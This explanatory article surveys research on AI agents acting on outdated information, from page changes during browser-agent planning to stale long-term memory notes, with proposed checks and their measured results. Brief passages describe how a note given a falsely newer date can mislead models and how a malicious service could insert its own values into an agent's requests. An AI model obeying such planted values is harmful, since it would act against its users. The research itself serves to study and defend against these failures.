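Even a fresh check can go out of date within seconds. A browser agent captures the page, sends it to a language model, waits for a decision and then clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Atomicity for Agents* that each decision takes 5 to 15 seconds. The page keeps running during that time. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover the spot the agent was about to click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured a similar delay in an agent that operates a desktop computer. Over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the time from screenshot to action averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2.

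The formula for stale labels applies to seconds as well as years. If a page changes in some relevant way once a minute on average, a plan that takes 10 seconds has a 15% chance of being out of date when the agent acts.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The built pages changed on a fixed schedule while the agent was planning. An agent failed a case if it acted on the page's earlier content rather than its current content.

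| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box covers the link that the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it for $600 or less | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes aimed each click at a specific page element, such as a link. If the element moved, the click still reached it, and if it disappeared, the action usually just failed. The other seven clicked on a screen position, where something else can replace what the agent saw, as can happen with a tool's name in Cursor. Aiming at an element did not help when the data changed, because "Buy" was still the right button after the price had gone up.

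These results show that agents can fail in this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The failures also differ in seriousness, and include both reporting a slightly old price for Apple shares and buying a ticket for $100 more than the user allowed.

### A check just before the click

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose a monitor that starts when the agent captures the page and records changes to the page's text, structure and element sizes while the model plans. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. If it contains a change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

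The researchers added this check to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the check and in none with it. A written instruction to be cautious about page updates made no measurable difference, because the agent still planned from one version of the page and acted on another.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check of the page and the click. For a page that changes once a minute, this lowers the chance of acting on an outdated plan from 15% to 0.2%. The researchers tried to time page changes to fall within the gap and succeeded 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed delay and 3 times in 1,000 with a random one.

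However, preventing a mistaken click does not finish the task. If prices on a page refresh every few seconds, the monitor will almost always find a change after ten seconds of planning, and the agent will keep stopping. Advertisements and other harmless updates can also stop it, and the study does not include a rate for these needless stops. Each stop alerts the user, so on a busy page the check could bring back the approval fatigue that developers are trying to reduce.

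Comparing screenshots would filter out some of this activity, but it would also miss changes that matter. When Xu tested a check based on screenshots and the arrangement of windows, it missed almost every change that affected how a web page worked but not how it looked.

### Gaps between one tool and the next

Information an agent has read can also change between two steps of a task. For example, an agent finds a free hour in a shared calendar, but a colleague takes it before the agent can book it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a set of test tasks called TOCTOU-Bench to study this problem. They began with 97 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and kept 66 that required at least two tool calls. They hand-labelled 56 of these as vulnerable, meaning that a later step relied on something that could have changed since an earlier step read it.

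They tested three defences:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring.** The OpenAI model GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the tools and marks pairs that could form a risky check and use. A program halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. This detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans.
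- **Tool fusing.** The software replaces a marked pair of tools with one tool that does both jobs. In the messaging tasks, the average time between the two steps fell from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could be due to chance. The 12% figure is also hard to interpret, because the agent made vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks (83%) and Lilienthal and Hong do not explain why so few executed runs counted as vulnerable.

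The modest result is largely due to how the defences work. The users' requests were so explicit that rewording them left the agent few other ways to do the task. The monitor judged the tools by their descriptions alone, whereas the people who labelled the tasks also considered the request and the plan. Fusing then relied on the monitor, so any pair that GPT-4o failed to mark stayed separate. A newer model that also read the request and the plan might detect more. There is little other research. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review published in July 2026, lists only two papers on check-to-use gaps, this one and the Ohio State study.

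### Making the check and the use one step

An *atomic operation* closes the gap between check and use by combining them into a single step that nothing can interrupt. With a limit order, for example, a buyer tells a stock exchange to buy a share only at $600 or less, and the exchange applies that limit as it makes the trade. A database does the same when it subtracts $50 from an account only if the account holds at least $50.

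Operating systems offer similar protection for files. Jiang and colleagues explain that if a program checks a file by name and then opens it by name, it may open a different file, because someone can change what the name refers to in between. A safer program opens the file first and then checks the open file, or uses a single system call that does both. The approval system of Kodathala and colleagues applies the same principle by running the stored action itself, so the agent cannot substitute another.

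Browsers have no such operation for outside agents. An agent cannot pause a page while it decides, and the browser treats its click like any other input. The Ohio State researchers suggest that browsers could briefly freeze the relevant part of a page while the agent acts. Alternatively, an agent could attach a condition to its click, such as a match with a hash of the button and price it had seen. The browser would click only if the condition still held, and would otherwise signal the agent to check the page again. Because the hash would cover only the parts of the page that mattered to the decision, a change in an unrelated advertisement would not stop the task.

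Lilienthal and Hong describe their fused tools as atomic, but the remaining 0.07-second gap suggests that each one still runs two separate steps. Unless the calendar locks the free hour, a colleague could still take it between those steps. Fusing also prevents the model from reasoning about the first tool's result before the second runs. That is acceptable for "book the room if it is free", because the user can state the condition in advance, but not for "reply if this email looks genuine", because the model needs seconds to judge the email and that delay creates the gap.

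For such decisions, an agent can check its work after acting. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a model compare the new page with the intended result and make a new plan if the two do not match. This requires an extra model call for each action, and the model may misjudge the result. The check also comes too late to prevent a mistaken message or payment.

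## Language-model agents that act on outdated memories

An agent that works for the same user for months needs facts from earlier conversations, such as where the user lives or which airline they prefer. Rereading every past conversation before each reply would be slow and expensive, so many agents keep short notes in long-term memory. Each note is a stored classification, and an agent may act on it long after the user's circumstances have changed.

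### Relevance and truth

Designs differ, but a typical agent builds and uses its memory in four steps:

1. A language model condenses a conversation into notes, such as "The user cycles to work".
2. The software saves each note with a date and converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When the user asks something, the software converts the question into a vector too and scores every note for similarity to it.
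4. It copies the highest-scoring notes into the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering.

A common score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the note's vector *m*:

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

The score is high when the note and the question concern the same subject, whether or not the note is still true. Suppose an agent stores a note that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and later stores another that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both notes match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* on 468 facts that had changed, such as people's teams and employers. The top-scoring note was out of date for 53% of the questions.

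Dating the notes helps only partly. When Murshed's software took the two most similar notes and put the newer one first, the top note was current for 93% of questions, up from 46%. But the old note nearly always remained among the five given to the model, and one of the two models tested answered less accurately than without the sorting. Murshed also compared two stores that ranked the same note first for every question, but only one still held the outdated notes lower down. When the notes had no dates, removing the outdated ones raised one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other's by 66.

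To remove an old note, the software must recognise that a new one describes the same fact. A store that matched full names exactly and overwrote old notes put the current fact first for 97% of questions when the notes used full names, but for only 17% when later notes used short forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A matcher that compared short sequences of letters raised this to 71%, and to 83% when it also resolved the name in the question.

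*Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives another estimate of the harm. Agents passed 75.8% of tests when the retrieved notes were clean and 6.0% when they included a harmful outdated one. If π is the share of retrievals that include such a note, the overall pass rate is

P(pass) = (1 − π) × 75.8% + π × 6.0%

Two of the systems compared had π values of 27% and 8%. By the formula, the system with the lower π should therefore have a pass rate about 13 points higher. The observed difference was 12 points, which supports the formula, but some of the gap between clean and contaminated cases could arise because questions that attract outdated notes are harder in other ways.

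### Changes that the user never states

In the Sagan example, the new note at least names a different team. A user's later statement may also invalidate a memory without mentioning the old fact, which *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls an implicit conflict. For example, a user asks for advice on gear for cycling to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention commuting, but an assistant that plans next week's commute by bicycle has missed what the injury means for cycling.

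The researchers used language models to write 400 such scenarios, which human experts checked and edited, and hid each pair of statements in a long history of unrelated conversations. In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another, as with the leg and the commute. Each scenario has three tests:

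- **Recognition.** Does the user still commute by cycling?
- **False premise.** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Adaptation.** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The best existing model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. The table averages the two kinds of conflict. LightMem is the best of the five existing memory systems tested, and CUPMem is a prototype that Chao and colleagues built as a remedy. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that scored 8.7% overall without them.

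| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 80.5% | 22.0% | 37.0% | 90.0% |
| False premise | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 76.5% |
| Adaptation | 63.0% | 23.0% | 15.5% | 37.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually recognised that a memory was outdated when asked about it directly, but usually accepted the old fact when the question was worded as if it were still true. It also did worse when a change in one attribute undermined another (46%) than when both statements concerned the same attribute (64%).

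Retrieval failures explain only part of this. LightMem retrieved the new statement in 77.5% of the recognition and false-premise tests, but in those cases it still failed 56% of the recognition tests and 99% of the false-premise tests. On the adaptation test, it retrieved the new statement 68% of the time and still failed 79% of those cases. Part of the problem was how it had stored the notes. When the new statement arrived, LightMem found the conflicting old note among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory, with nothing to indicate which was current.

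These percentages may not apply to ordinary use. Every history contains one planted conflict, and a language model graded the answers, although its grades agreed with human ones 95.8% of the time. Some conflicts are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, which is meant to show that the user has moved. A holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion equally well, so a careful assistant might ask before dropping the memory. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

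CUPMem resolves conflicts between old notes and a new statement when the statement arrives, before anyone asks a question. It sorts facts into a fixed set of categories, looks for old notes in any category that the new statement might affect, and has a model decide whether each note still holds, is outdated, needs replacing or has become uncertain. Later answers rely only on notes that passed this review. Outdated notes stay in an archive, which matters when a change is temporary, such as a cyclist's leg injury.

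This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on the recognition and false-premise tests. On adaptation, CUPMem scored well below Gemini with no memory system. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, though A-Mem cost $0.38 and scored only 5.1%. CUPMem's fixed categories also limit it to the kinds of facts its designers anticipated.

### Old notes with new dates

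Wrong dates can mislead an agent even when it also has current information. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 language model, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models chose among three actions in 300 short scenarios, half in a "Benefit" suite and half in a "Safety" suite.

The tasks in the Benefit suite require the model to use its memory. The user asks the agent to book "my usual airline", and the only evidence in the prompt is a note naming an airline the user no longer prefers. The models followed the outdated note in 92% to 100% of cases. This is weak evidence of bad judgement, because a sensible person with only that note would probably do the same.

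The Safety suite is more informative because the prompt also contains the current answer. For example, a calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B while an old note puts it in Room A. Without the note, every model was right at least 98% of the time. The researchers then made the old note look more credible in three stages, for instance by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. The table shows how often each model followed the old note.

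| Parameters | Plain old note | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The largest model never followed an old note when it was plain, but always followed the most credible-looking version. To find out which features made the difference, Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of four: whether the note was labeled as a note, whether its date was older or newer than the current entry's, whether its source sounded official, and whether it came first or last. A feature's effect is the average reliance on the old note in the eight combinations with that feature, minus the average in the eight without it.

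| Change to the old note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 points | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Newer date | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A newer date had the largest effect on the two bigger models. Reliance jumped as soon as the old note appeared to be one day newer than the current entry, and moving its date even later added little. In a separate test, the larger models correctly identified which date was later. They apparently applied a sensible rule, preferring newer information, to a false date. Restoring the label removed the jump, so the 56-point average does not show the difference between labelled and unlabelled notes.

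Even without an attacker, a note can end up with a misleading date. If an agent rewrites an old note during a tidy-up and stamps it with today's date, the note looks newer although nobody has checked the fact. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a memory system that compares contradictory notes before the model answers. When two notes have the same type and validity, the system keeps the one with the more recent maintenance time. This works if maintenance includes checking the fact, but if it only copies the old value forward, the system can keep the wrong note. A safer design would store the date of the last check separately from the date of the last edit.

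The study's largest model has 8 billion parameters, partly because the researchers had only a small share of computer memory, and the trend may not continue in much larger models. The four versions differ in training as well as size. The "calendar" was fixed text in the prompt, so no model could resolve the disagreement by querying a live tool again. The pattern does extend beyond Qwen, since a newer date raised reliance by 53 and 41 points in the two larger of three Llama models. It also extends beyond memory, since the Qwen models relied on the same wrong information at least as much when the prompt called it a document.

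### Settling conflicts before the model answers

Hu and Ramachandran also compared ways of presenting the conflict. When the prompt contained both items with neither marked, the four models were right 37% to 49% of the time. Adding a source and date to each item raised accuracy to 72% and 79% for the two smaller models and to 90% and 95% for the two larger ones. Removing the outdated item raised it to between 95% and 100%. This last result is an upper limit on what settling a conflict in advance could achieve, because the researchers already knew which item was outdated, whereas real software would have to find it.

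Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested a method that works without access to the correct answer. They used numbered facts in which a later fact may contradict an earlier one, and told the model in the prompt that higher numbers were newer. In the ordinary approach, the model reads ten retrieved facts and answers in one step. In their method, the model only lists the facts that fit the question, and a short program picks the one with the highest number.

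Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 67% to 78% on average, and from 61% to 82% on the longest collection. When a model instead of the program picked from the same kind of list, accuracy was still 76% on average and 82% on the longest collection, so the program itself contributed little. Most of the gain came from separating the search for candidates from the choice between them, though part of the difference may be due to the more random setting used in the one-step version.

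The method was right on 21.3% of questions where the one-step approach failed, but wrong on 10.5% where the one-step approach succeeded, partly because the listing step left out valid facts. On 45 questions about real dates in long chat histories, the method got 26 right and the one-step approach got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the method therefore comes only from facts with explicit version numbers.

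An agent that always follows its newest note will also resolve some conflicts wrongly. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes facts that have changed, facts that the user has corrected, and statements that hold in different contexts. A user may want quiet restaurants for business and lively ones with friends, so the newer request should not erase the older one.

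*Memanto* (2026) describes a system in which the agent must choose what to do when a new note contradicts an old one: replace the old note, keep it, or store both with a flag for a person to review. The system finds contradictions by comparing the meaning of notes of the same type, so it would probably catch two different project deadlines but could miss the conflict between the broken leg and the bicycle. Simpler detectors miss even more. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), software that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the memory collections that contained a conflict.

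### Notes derived from other notes

When an agent replaces an outdated note, other notes that depend on it stay unchanged. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, an agent may correct the address but still recommend a Sydney restaurant from a separate note. Hospital software has a similar problem when a cephalosporin warning is based on a mistaken penicillin allergy label.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses outdated memories by storing links between notes. The idea dates back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and reconsidered it when a reason no longer held. In PACMI, a language model decides which old notes a new statement replaces, and the software marks those "superseded". The software then follows the links from the superseded notes. A claim based on a superseded note becomes "needs verification",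 and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". Everything else stays "active".

The software prioritises active notes for questions about the present and old notes for questions about the past. Before each answer, another model call checks the question for an outdated assumption and, if it finds one, adds the correction to the prompt.

On 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, with 3 errors, and the best alternative answered 90% correctly, with 29. Both made 100 extra model calls, one per update, but PACMI also made 300 more, one per question, to check for outdated assumptions. These checks would add few calls for an agent that stores many updates and answers few questions.

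The links may have contributed little to the result. PACMI made 11 errors without the step that follows them, compared with 3 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Accuracy fell to 83% without the check for outdated assumptions. Each test case had only six old notes, and PACMI put up to five entries in the prompt, so the prompt almost always included the new fact, whether or not the software had marked the notes that depended on the old fact. Links might matter more in a memory of thousands of notes, but nobody has tested PACMI at that scale.

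The researchers also supplied the links by hand. A working agent would have to record them as it wrote each note or infer them later, and a missing link would leave a derived note active. PACMI only ranks notes marked "needs verification" lower and does not make anyone verify them, even when the mark is correct.

Keeping old notes had a clearer benefit. PACMI answered all the questions about the past, while a comparison system that rewrote notes in place answered 42% of them.

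### A version number from the source

An agent doesn't have to guess whether a fact has changed if the source of the fact sends a notice when it changes. Wu and Canedo (2026) test this in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* with agents that send requests to online services. When a service rejects a request, it may return a suggested correction, such as adding a promotional code. The agent can store the correction and reuse it, but the stored code will fail once the service replaces it.

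Under an invalidation contract, the service specifies which of its data tables a suggestion depends on, and every response lists the current version of each table. The agent saves the version with the suggestion and discards the suggestion when the version changes. This is like attaching a hash to an approval, except that the agent relies on the service to report the change.

When the agent discarded every suggestion from a table after any change to it, only about one in four of the discarded suggestions was outdated. With four of the seven models tested, this cut first-try success from 67% to zero on a task whose stored correction was still valid. When the service's report identified the exact row that had changed, the agent discarded only outdated suggestions, and success returned to 67%.

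Row-level notices raised the share of tasks in which the agent applied the right correction at the first attempt by 0 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with memory that never discarded anything. Compared with no memory, memory with these notices reduced token use by 6% to 33%, and memory without them reduced it by 5% to 28%.

Some models gained little because they seldom used what they had stored. Claude Sonnet 5 applied the promotional-code correction in only 11% of eligible cases. It often accepted corrections that changed an existing value, but rarely accepted ones that added a field to the request. As a result, it still did most of the work that its memory was supposed to save, even though that memory was up to date.

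The contract made the service's responses 15% larger on average. It could also do harm when the data had not changed. In one such run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied all of the stored corrections without the notices but 82% of them with the notices. Wu and Canedo tested the contract only on two services built for the study, so the gains with commercial services are unknown.

The method also depends on an honest service. An agent can keep using an outdated correction indefinitely if the service never updates its version numbers, and has to discard good entries if the service changes them constantly. The agents also had instructions to copy corrections word for word, so a malicious service could insert its own values into their next request.

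Version numbers work for facts that a service controls, such as prices and promotional codes. A user's commute has no version number, so the agent has to infer from conversation that it has changed or ask the user, and it can make only a limited number of these checks.

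## Which memories an agent chooses to re-check

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Kazuki Nakayashiki studies which memories agents check when they can check only a few. The agents in the experiment inherited one-line memories with links to their source records. They seldom checked a memory that ruled out an action, and they usually obeyed the ban even after a newer record had withdrawn it.

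### One episode from start to finish

The agent works for a fictional software company and inherits six memories from earlier agents and analysts. Five describe things that worked, such as a shorter setup process for new customers. The sixth, from day 31, records that discounts raised new accounts by 31% and revenue by 18%, but that renewals fell by 12 points. It labels discounts "unsuitable for repeat use".

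On day 76, a competitor is winning customers with low prices, and fewer of the company's new customers are completing setup. The agent can run one of five experiments that week. Before it chooses, it may read the source records behind two of the six memories.

Nakayashiki describes an episode in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, planned to show new customers in-product messages encouraging them to start using the product. The model rejected discounts because of the fall in renewals. For its two checks, it chose the memories about the shorter setup and the messages, both of which supported its plan, and called them "proven levers" before seeing either record.

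In this episode the experiment's software returned one of the two chosen records, the one on the shorter setup, but replaced the other, on the messages, with the record on discounts. The discount record confirmed the fall in renewals. Beneath it was a newer record, from day 68. According to that record, the fall was due to an error in grouping customers, customers who had received discounts renewed as often as others, and the company now approved discounts as a response to price competition.

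On day 79 the competitor cut its prices again, and the agent had to decide what to do with no checks left. It chose a small discount trial and cited the newer record. Agents that had not seen that record almost never made this choice. Of the 118 agents in the main run that picked both records to re-check themselves and missed the one on discounts, 116 followed the old ban.

This ban was wrong from the start because it was based on an erroneous measurement. In a second scenario, the ban was right at first but became outdated. A memory warns against relying on a cheap supplier that used to deliver late but has since become punctual. The results were similar in both scenarios.

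### What the agents checked and what they decided

The main run had 1,800 episodes with six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. When the discount memory stated the ban, agents asked for its source in 20.1% of episodes, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked two of the six memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the ban with neutral statements, agents asked for the memory's source in 66.9% of episodes.

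When agents chose their own two checks, they followed the outdated ban in 77.3% of decisions. Using one of the two checks on the ban's source raised the number of correct decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150. Nakayashiki repeated the comparison several times.

| Run | Correct with the agent's own checks | Correct with one check forced |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
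| Supplier scenario | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Supplier scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Conditions in random order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The first supplier run mistakenly gave agents a good reason to avoid the cheap supplier, because the contract was due to expire in three days and that supplier had needed six weeks to get started. Correcting the sentence that created this conflict removed most of the remaining errors.

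Most of the effect comes from the content of the record agents were forced to check. When the source still supported the ban, forcing the check changed one decision in 150. In the random-order run, agents made 35 correct decisions when forced to look at some other record, compared with 24 when they chose which record to check, and much of that small difference was probably chance.

Agents that saw the withdrawal nearly always acted on it, including all 32 that found it through their own checks in the main run. A few still avoided discounts, for instance because they distrusted a single, conveniently timed re-analysis. The scoring counts these decisions as wrong, although the caution is defensible.

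How often agents chose to re-check the source of a ban varied widely between models and scenarios. In the main run's comparison, Claude Opus 5 never chose it, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 76% of episodes. Haiku 4.5 rarely chose it in the discount scenario but always did in the corrected supplier scenario. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that checks a ban in one task will check one in another.

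### Why the forced check is only a measuring device

The forced check relies on Nakayashiki's knowledge of which memory matters. A working agent that already knew which ban was out of date would not need to check it. The 145 correct decisions therefore show how much harm came from checking other memories, but not how an agent could choose better.

A memory store could include a field that identifies the record to check first. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) tests such a field. In its studies the field identifies the right record, so a working system would still need a way to fill it in correctly.

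The experiment also does not show that the agents chose unwisely on average. When the ban still held, agents with their own checks made the right decision in 149 of 150 episodes. Moving a check to the ban would leave some other memory unchecked, and it would correct fewer than one decision in a hundred if one such ban in a hundred is out of date, but about 15 if one in five is.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to ordinary use, because Nakayashiki wrote the newer records and did not measure how often real bans go out of date. The stores held only six memories, and one author designed and ran every replication. The public archive contains the prompts and answers from every completed episode, so other researchers can check the counts.

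### What changed the agents' own choices

A larger budget removed the neglect. Nakayashiki allowed between one and four checks and recorded how often agents chose the ban's source.

| Checks allowed | Agents chose the ban's source | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

The agents evidently ranked the ban below two or three other memories but did not avoid checking it. When they had four checks, requiring them to use one on the ban's source raised correct decisions by only 11 percentage points. Allowing proportionally as many checks is impractical for an agent with thousands of memories, since it would have to check two-thirds of them before each decision.

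Showing dates did not noticeably help. In another test, each memory showed the date of its latest source record, and three of the six memories, including the ban, had a record newer than the memory. The share of agents choosing the outdated ban's source went from 19.3% to 15.3%, a difference that could be chance and does not rule out a small benefit or a small harm. Agents did choose changed records more often, but mainly one about a simpler sign-up form. They could see from the date that a record had changed, but not whether the change affected the decision. Agents were also told that the archive would return the original record, which may have weakened the cue.

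A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the available actions worked much better, even though it did not identify any particular memory. The store for this test had three memories that stated limits, one of them outdated. With two checks, agents chose the outdated memory in 99.7% of episodes, up from 10.0%, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150.

An agent that picked two of the three limits at random would find the outdated one 67% of the time, so that test was fairly easy. With a single check, agents given the instruction that mentioned limits found the outdated one in 43.7% of episodes, compared with 33% for a random pick, and two of the six models did worse than random. An instruction to prefer the oldest memories had no effect with a single check, so the mention of limits mattered.

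The outdated ban was also the one that blocked the tempting action. If it had concerned something else, or if dozens of memories had stated limits, the same instruction could have led the agent to re-check bans that were still in force.

### The positive-test strategy

Nakayashiki compares the agents' choices with the *positive-test strategy*, a habit psychologists have observed in people. A person using it tests a belief by examining cases where the belief predicts a "yes".

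In a classic experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so only a set that didn't match the person's guess, such as 1, 2, 3, could reveal the mistake.

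Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing the cases a belief picks out is often sensible, and that it differs from trying to protect the belief. This strategy works well when the belief picks out a small group and the thing it predicts is rare. Suppose 10 of a factory's 1,000 parts are faulty, and an engineer believes they are the 10 made by a particular machine. In fact, 8 of that machine's parts are faulty, and so are 2 of the other 990. Inspecting one of the machine's parts has a 20% chance of exposing an error in the engineer's belief, compared with about 0.2% for one of the others. The strategy fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the true rule, so every positive test gives a "yes".

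The agents' choice of which memories to check resembles this strategy. Haiku 4.5 checked the two memories that supported its plan, and Nakayashiki's earlier work had found the same tendency across models. These checks could have revealed that the plan was bad, but not that the agent had rejected a good alternative. An agent that obeys a ban on discounts also never sees how discounts would turn out, just as a patient labelled allergic to penicillin rarely receives the dose that would refute the label.

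The resemblance is limited. The agents readily changed course when they saw the newer record, so any bias was in how they sought evidence, not in how they weighed it. Nakayashiki did not establish why the agents left the ban unchecked. They may have favoured their own plan or treated a firmly worded prohibition as settled.

The timing of the scenario also makes the choice more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. On day 76, when the agents chose which memories to check, none of those in the episodes with a withdrawn ban intended to offer discounts. Discounts became the obvious response only after the second price cut, when the agents could no longer check anything. An agent that expected to make only one decision had good reason to check the memories behind it, but one that will face several should also consider which rejected option it might soon need.

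### ERRAND: a price for each re-check

Preferring to re-check memories that state limits is a rough way to find the errors that would do the most harm. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) instead calculates the value of each check. Its agent carries out orders in a simulated world using 26 stored facts, such as whether a path is open or which fuse a device needs. The facts change without notice. At each step the agent can either work or re-check a fact, so every check delays the work.

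A separate program decides when to check, without consulting the language model:

1. It estimates the probability *q* that each stored fact is out of date.
2. It updates *q* whenever the agent's ordinary work happens to confirm or contradict the fact, which costs nothing.
3. It calculates what a deliberate check would be worth and divides by the number of actions the check would take.
4. It orders the check only if the result exceeds the current price of an action. The price rises when the agent is using up its allowance of checks and falls when it is not.

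If facts change at rate λ and change back at rate μ, the probability that a fact is out of date a time *t* after a check is

q(t) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)·t))

At two of the study's rates, λ = 0.002 and μ = 0.0025 per step, *q* is 16% after 100 steps and 40% after 500. It never exceeds 44% because some facts return to their old values, which is also why the program keeps the old value when it stores a new one.

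To value a check, the program considers what the agent would do without it. If the agent uses the fact, it risks a loss ℓ when the fact is out of date. If it sets the fact aside, it gives up a gain *g* when the fact is still true. The better choice has the smaller expected loss, and a check would remove that loss:

value = min(q·ℓ, (1 − q)·g)

The table shows the result for ℓ = 6 and *g* = 4.

| Chance that the fact is out of date | Expected loss from using it | Expected loss from setting it aside | Value of a check |
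|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 99% | 5.94 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An agent does not re-check a stored fact when it is nearly certain whether the fact is right. It uses a fact that is almost surely right and sets aside one that is almost surely wrong, and a check would seldom change either decision. A check is most valuable when the expected loss from using the fact equals the expected loss from setting it aside.

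The program then multiplies the value by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer will stay useful, and applies a discount for location. If the agent will use a fact five times and a check takes three actions, the check is worth 0.1 per action when *q* is 1% and 1.0 when *q* is 10%, ignoring the discount. If the program requires a value of 0.5 per action, it would order the check only in the 10% case. If the agent will use the fact 50 times, the check would be worth ordering even at 1%.

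### How well the pricing worked

Wu and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for 2,000 steps per run and limited how many actions it could use for checks. The table shows the agent's success rate on the steps that the stored facts could affect.

| How the agent chose its checks | 6 actions per 100 steps | 12 per 100 | 24 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
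| Random fact | 55.1% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Fixed schedule | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Most doubtful fact first | 57.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| ERRAND | 65.8% | 71.9% | 71.5% |

Checking the most doubtful fact first was hardly better than checking at random, because a fact can be doubtful without affecting the task. With no limit on checks, that method used 71% of its steps on them and succeeded 67.4% of the time. ERRAND limited its own checks to 11% of steps and succeeded 71.4% of the time.

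The researchers controlled the agent's world, so they could hide every outdated fact, but doing so gave a success rate of only 53.8%. In the earlier tests of conflicting notes, removing the outdated note helped because the current one was also in the prompt. Here the agent had no replacement until it looked for one.

ERRAND's advantage was much smaller on a narrower measure, which counts only steps where the agent used a stored fact. With 12 actions per 100 steps, ERRAND led the most-doubtful-first method by 1.8 percentage points, a gap that could be chance. In a matched comparison where more of the work took place away from the agent's usual routes, it led by 4.9 points, which is unlikely to be chance. On the broader measure, its 10-point lead shrank to 2 points with a model half the size.

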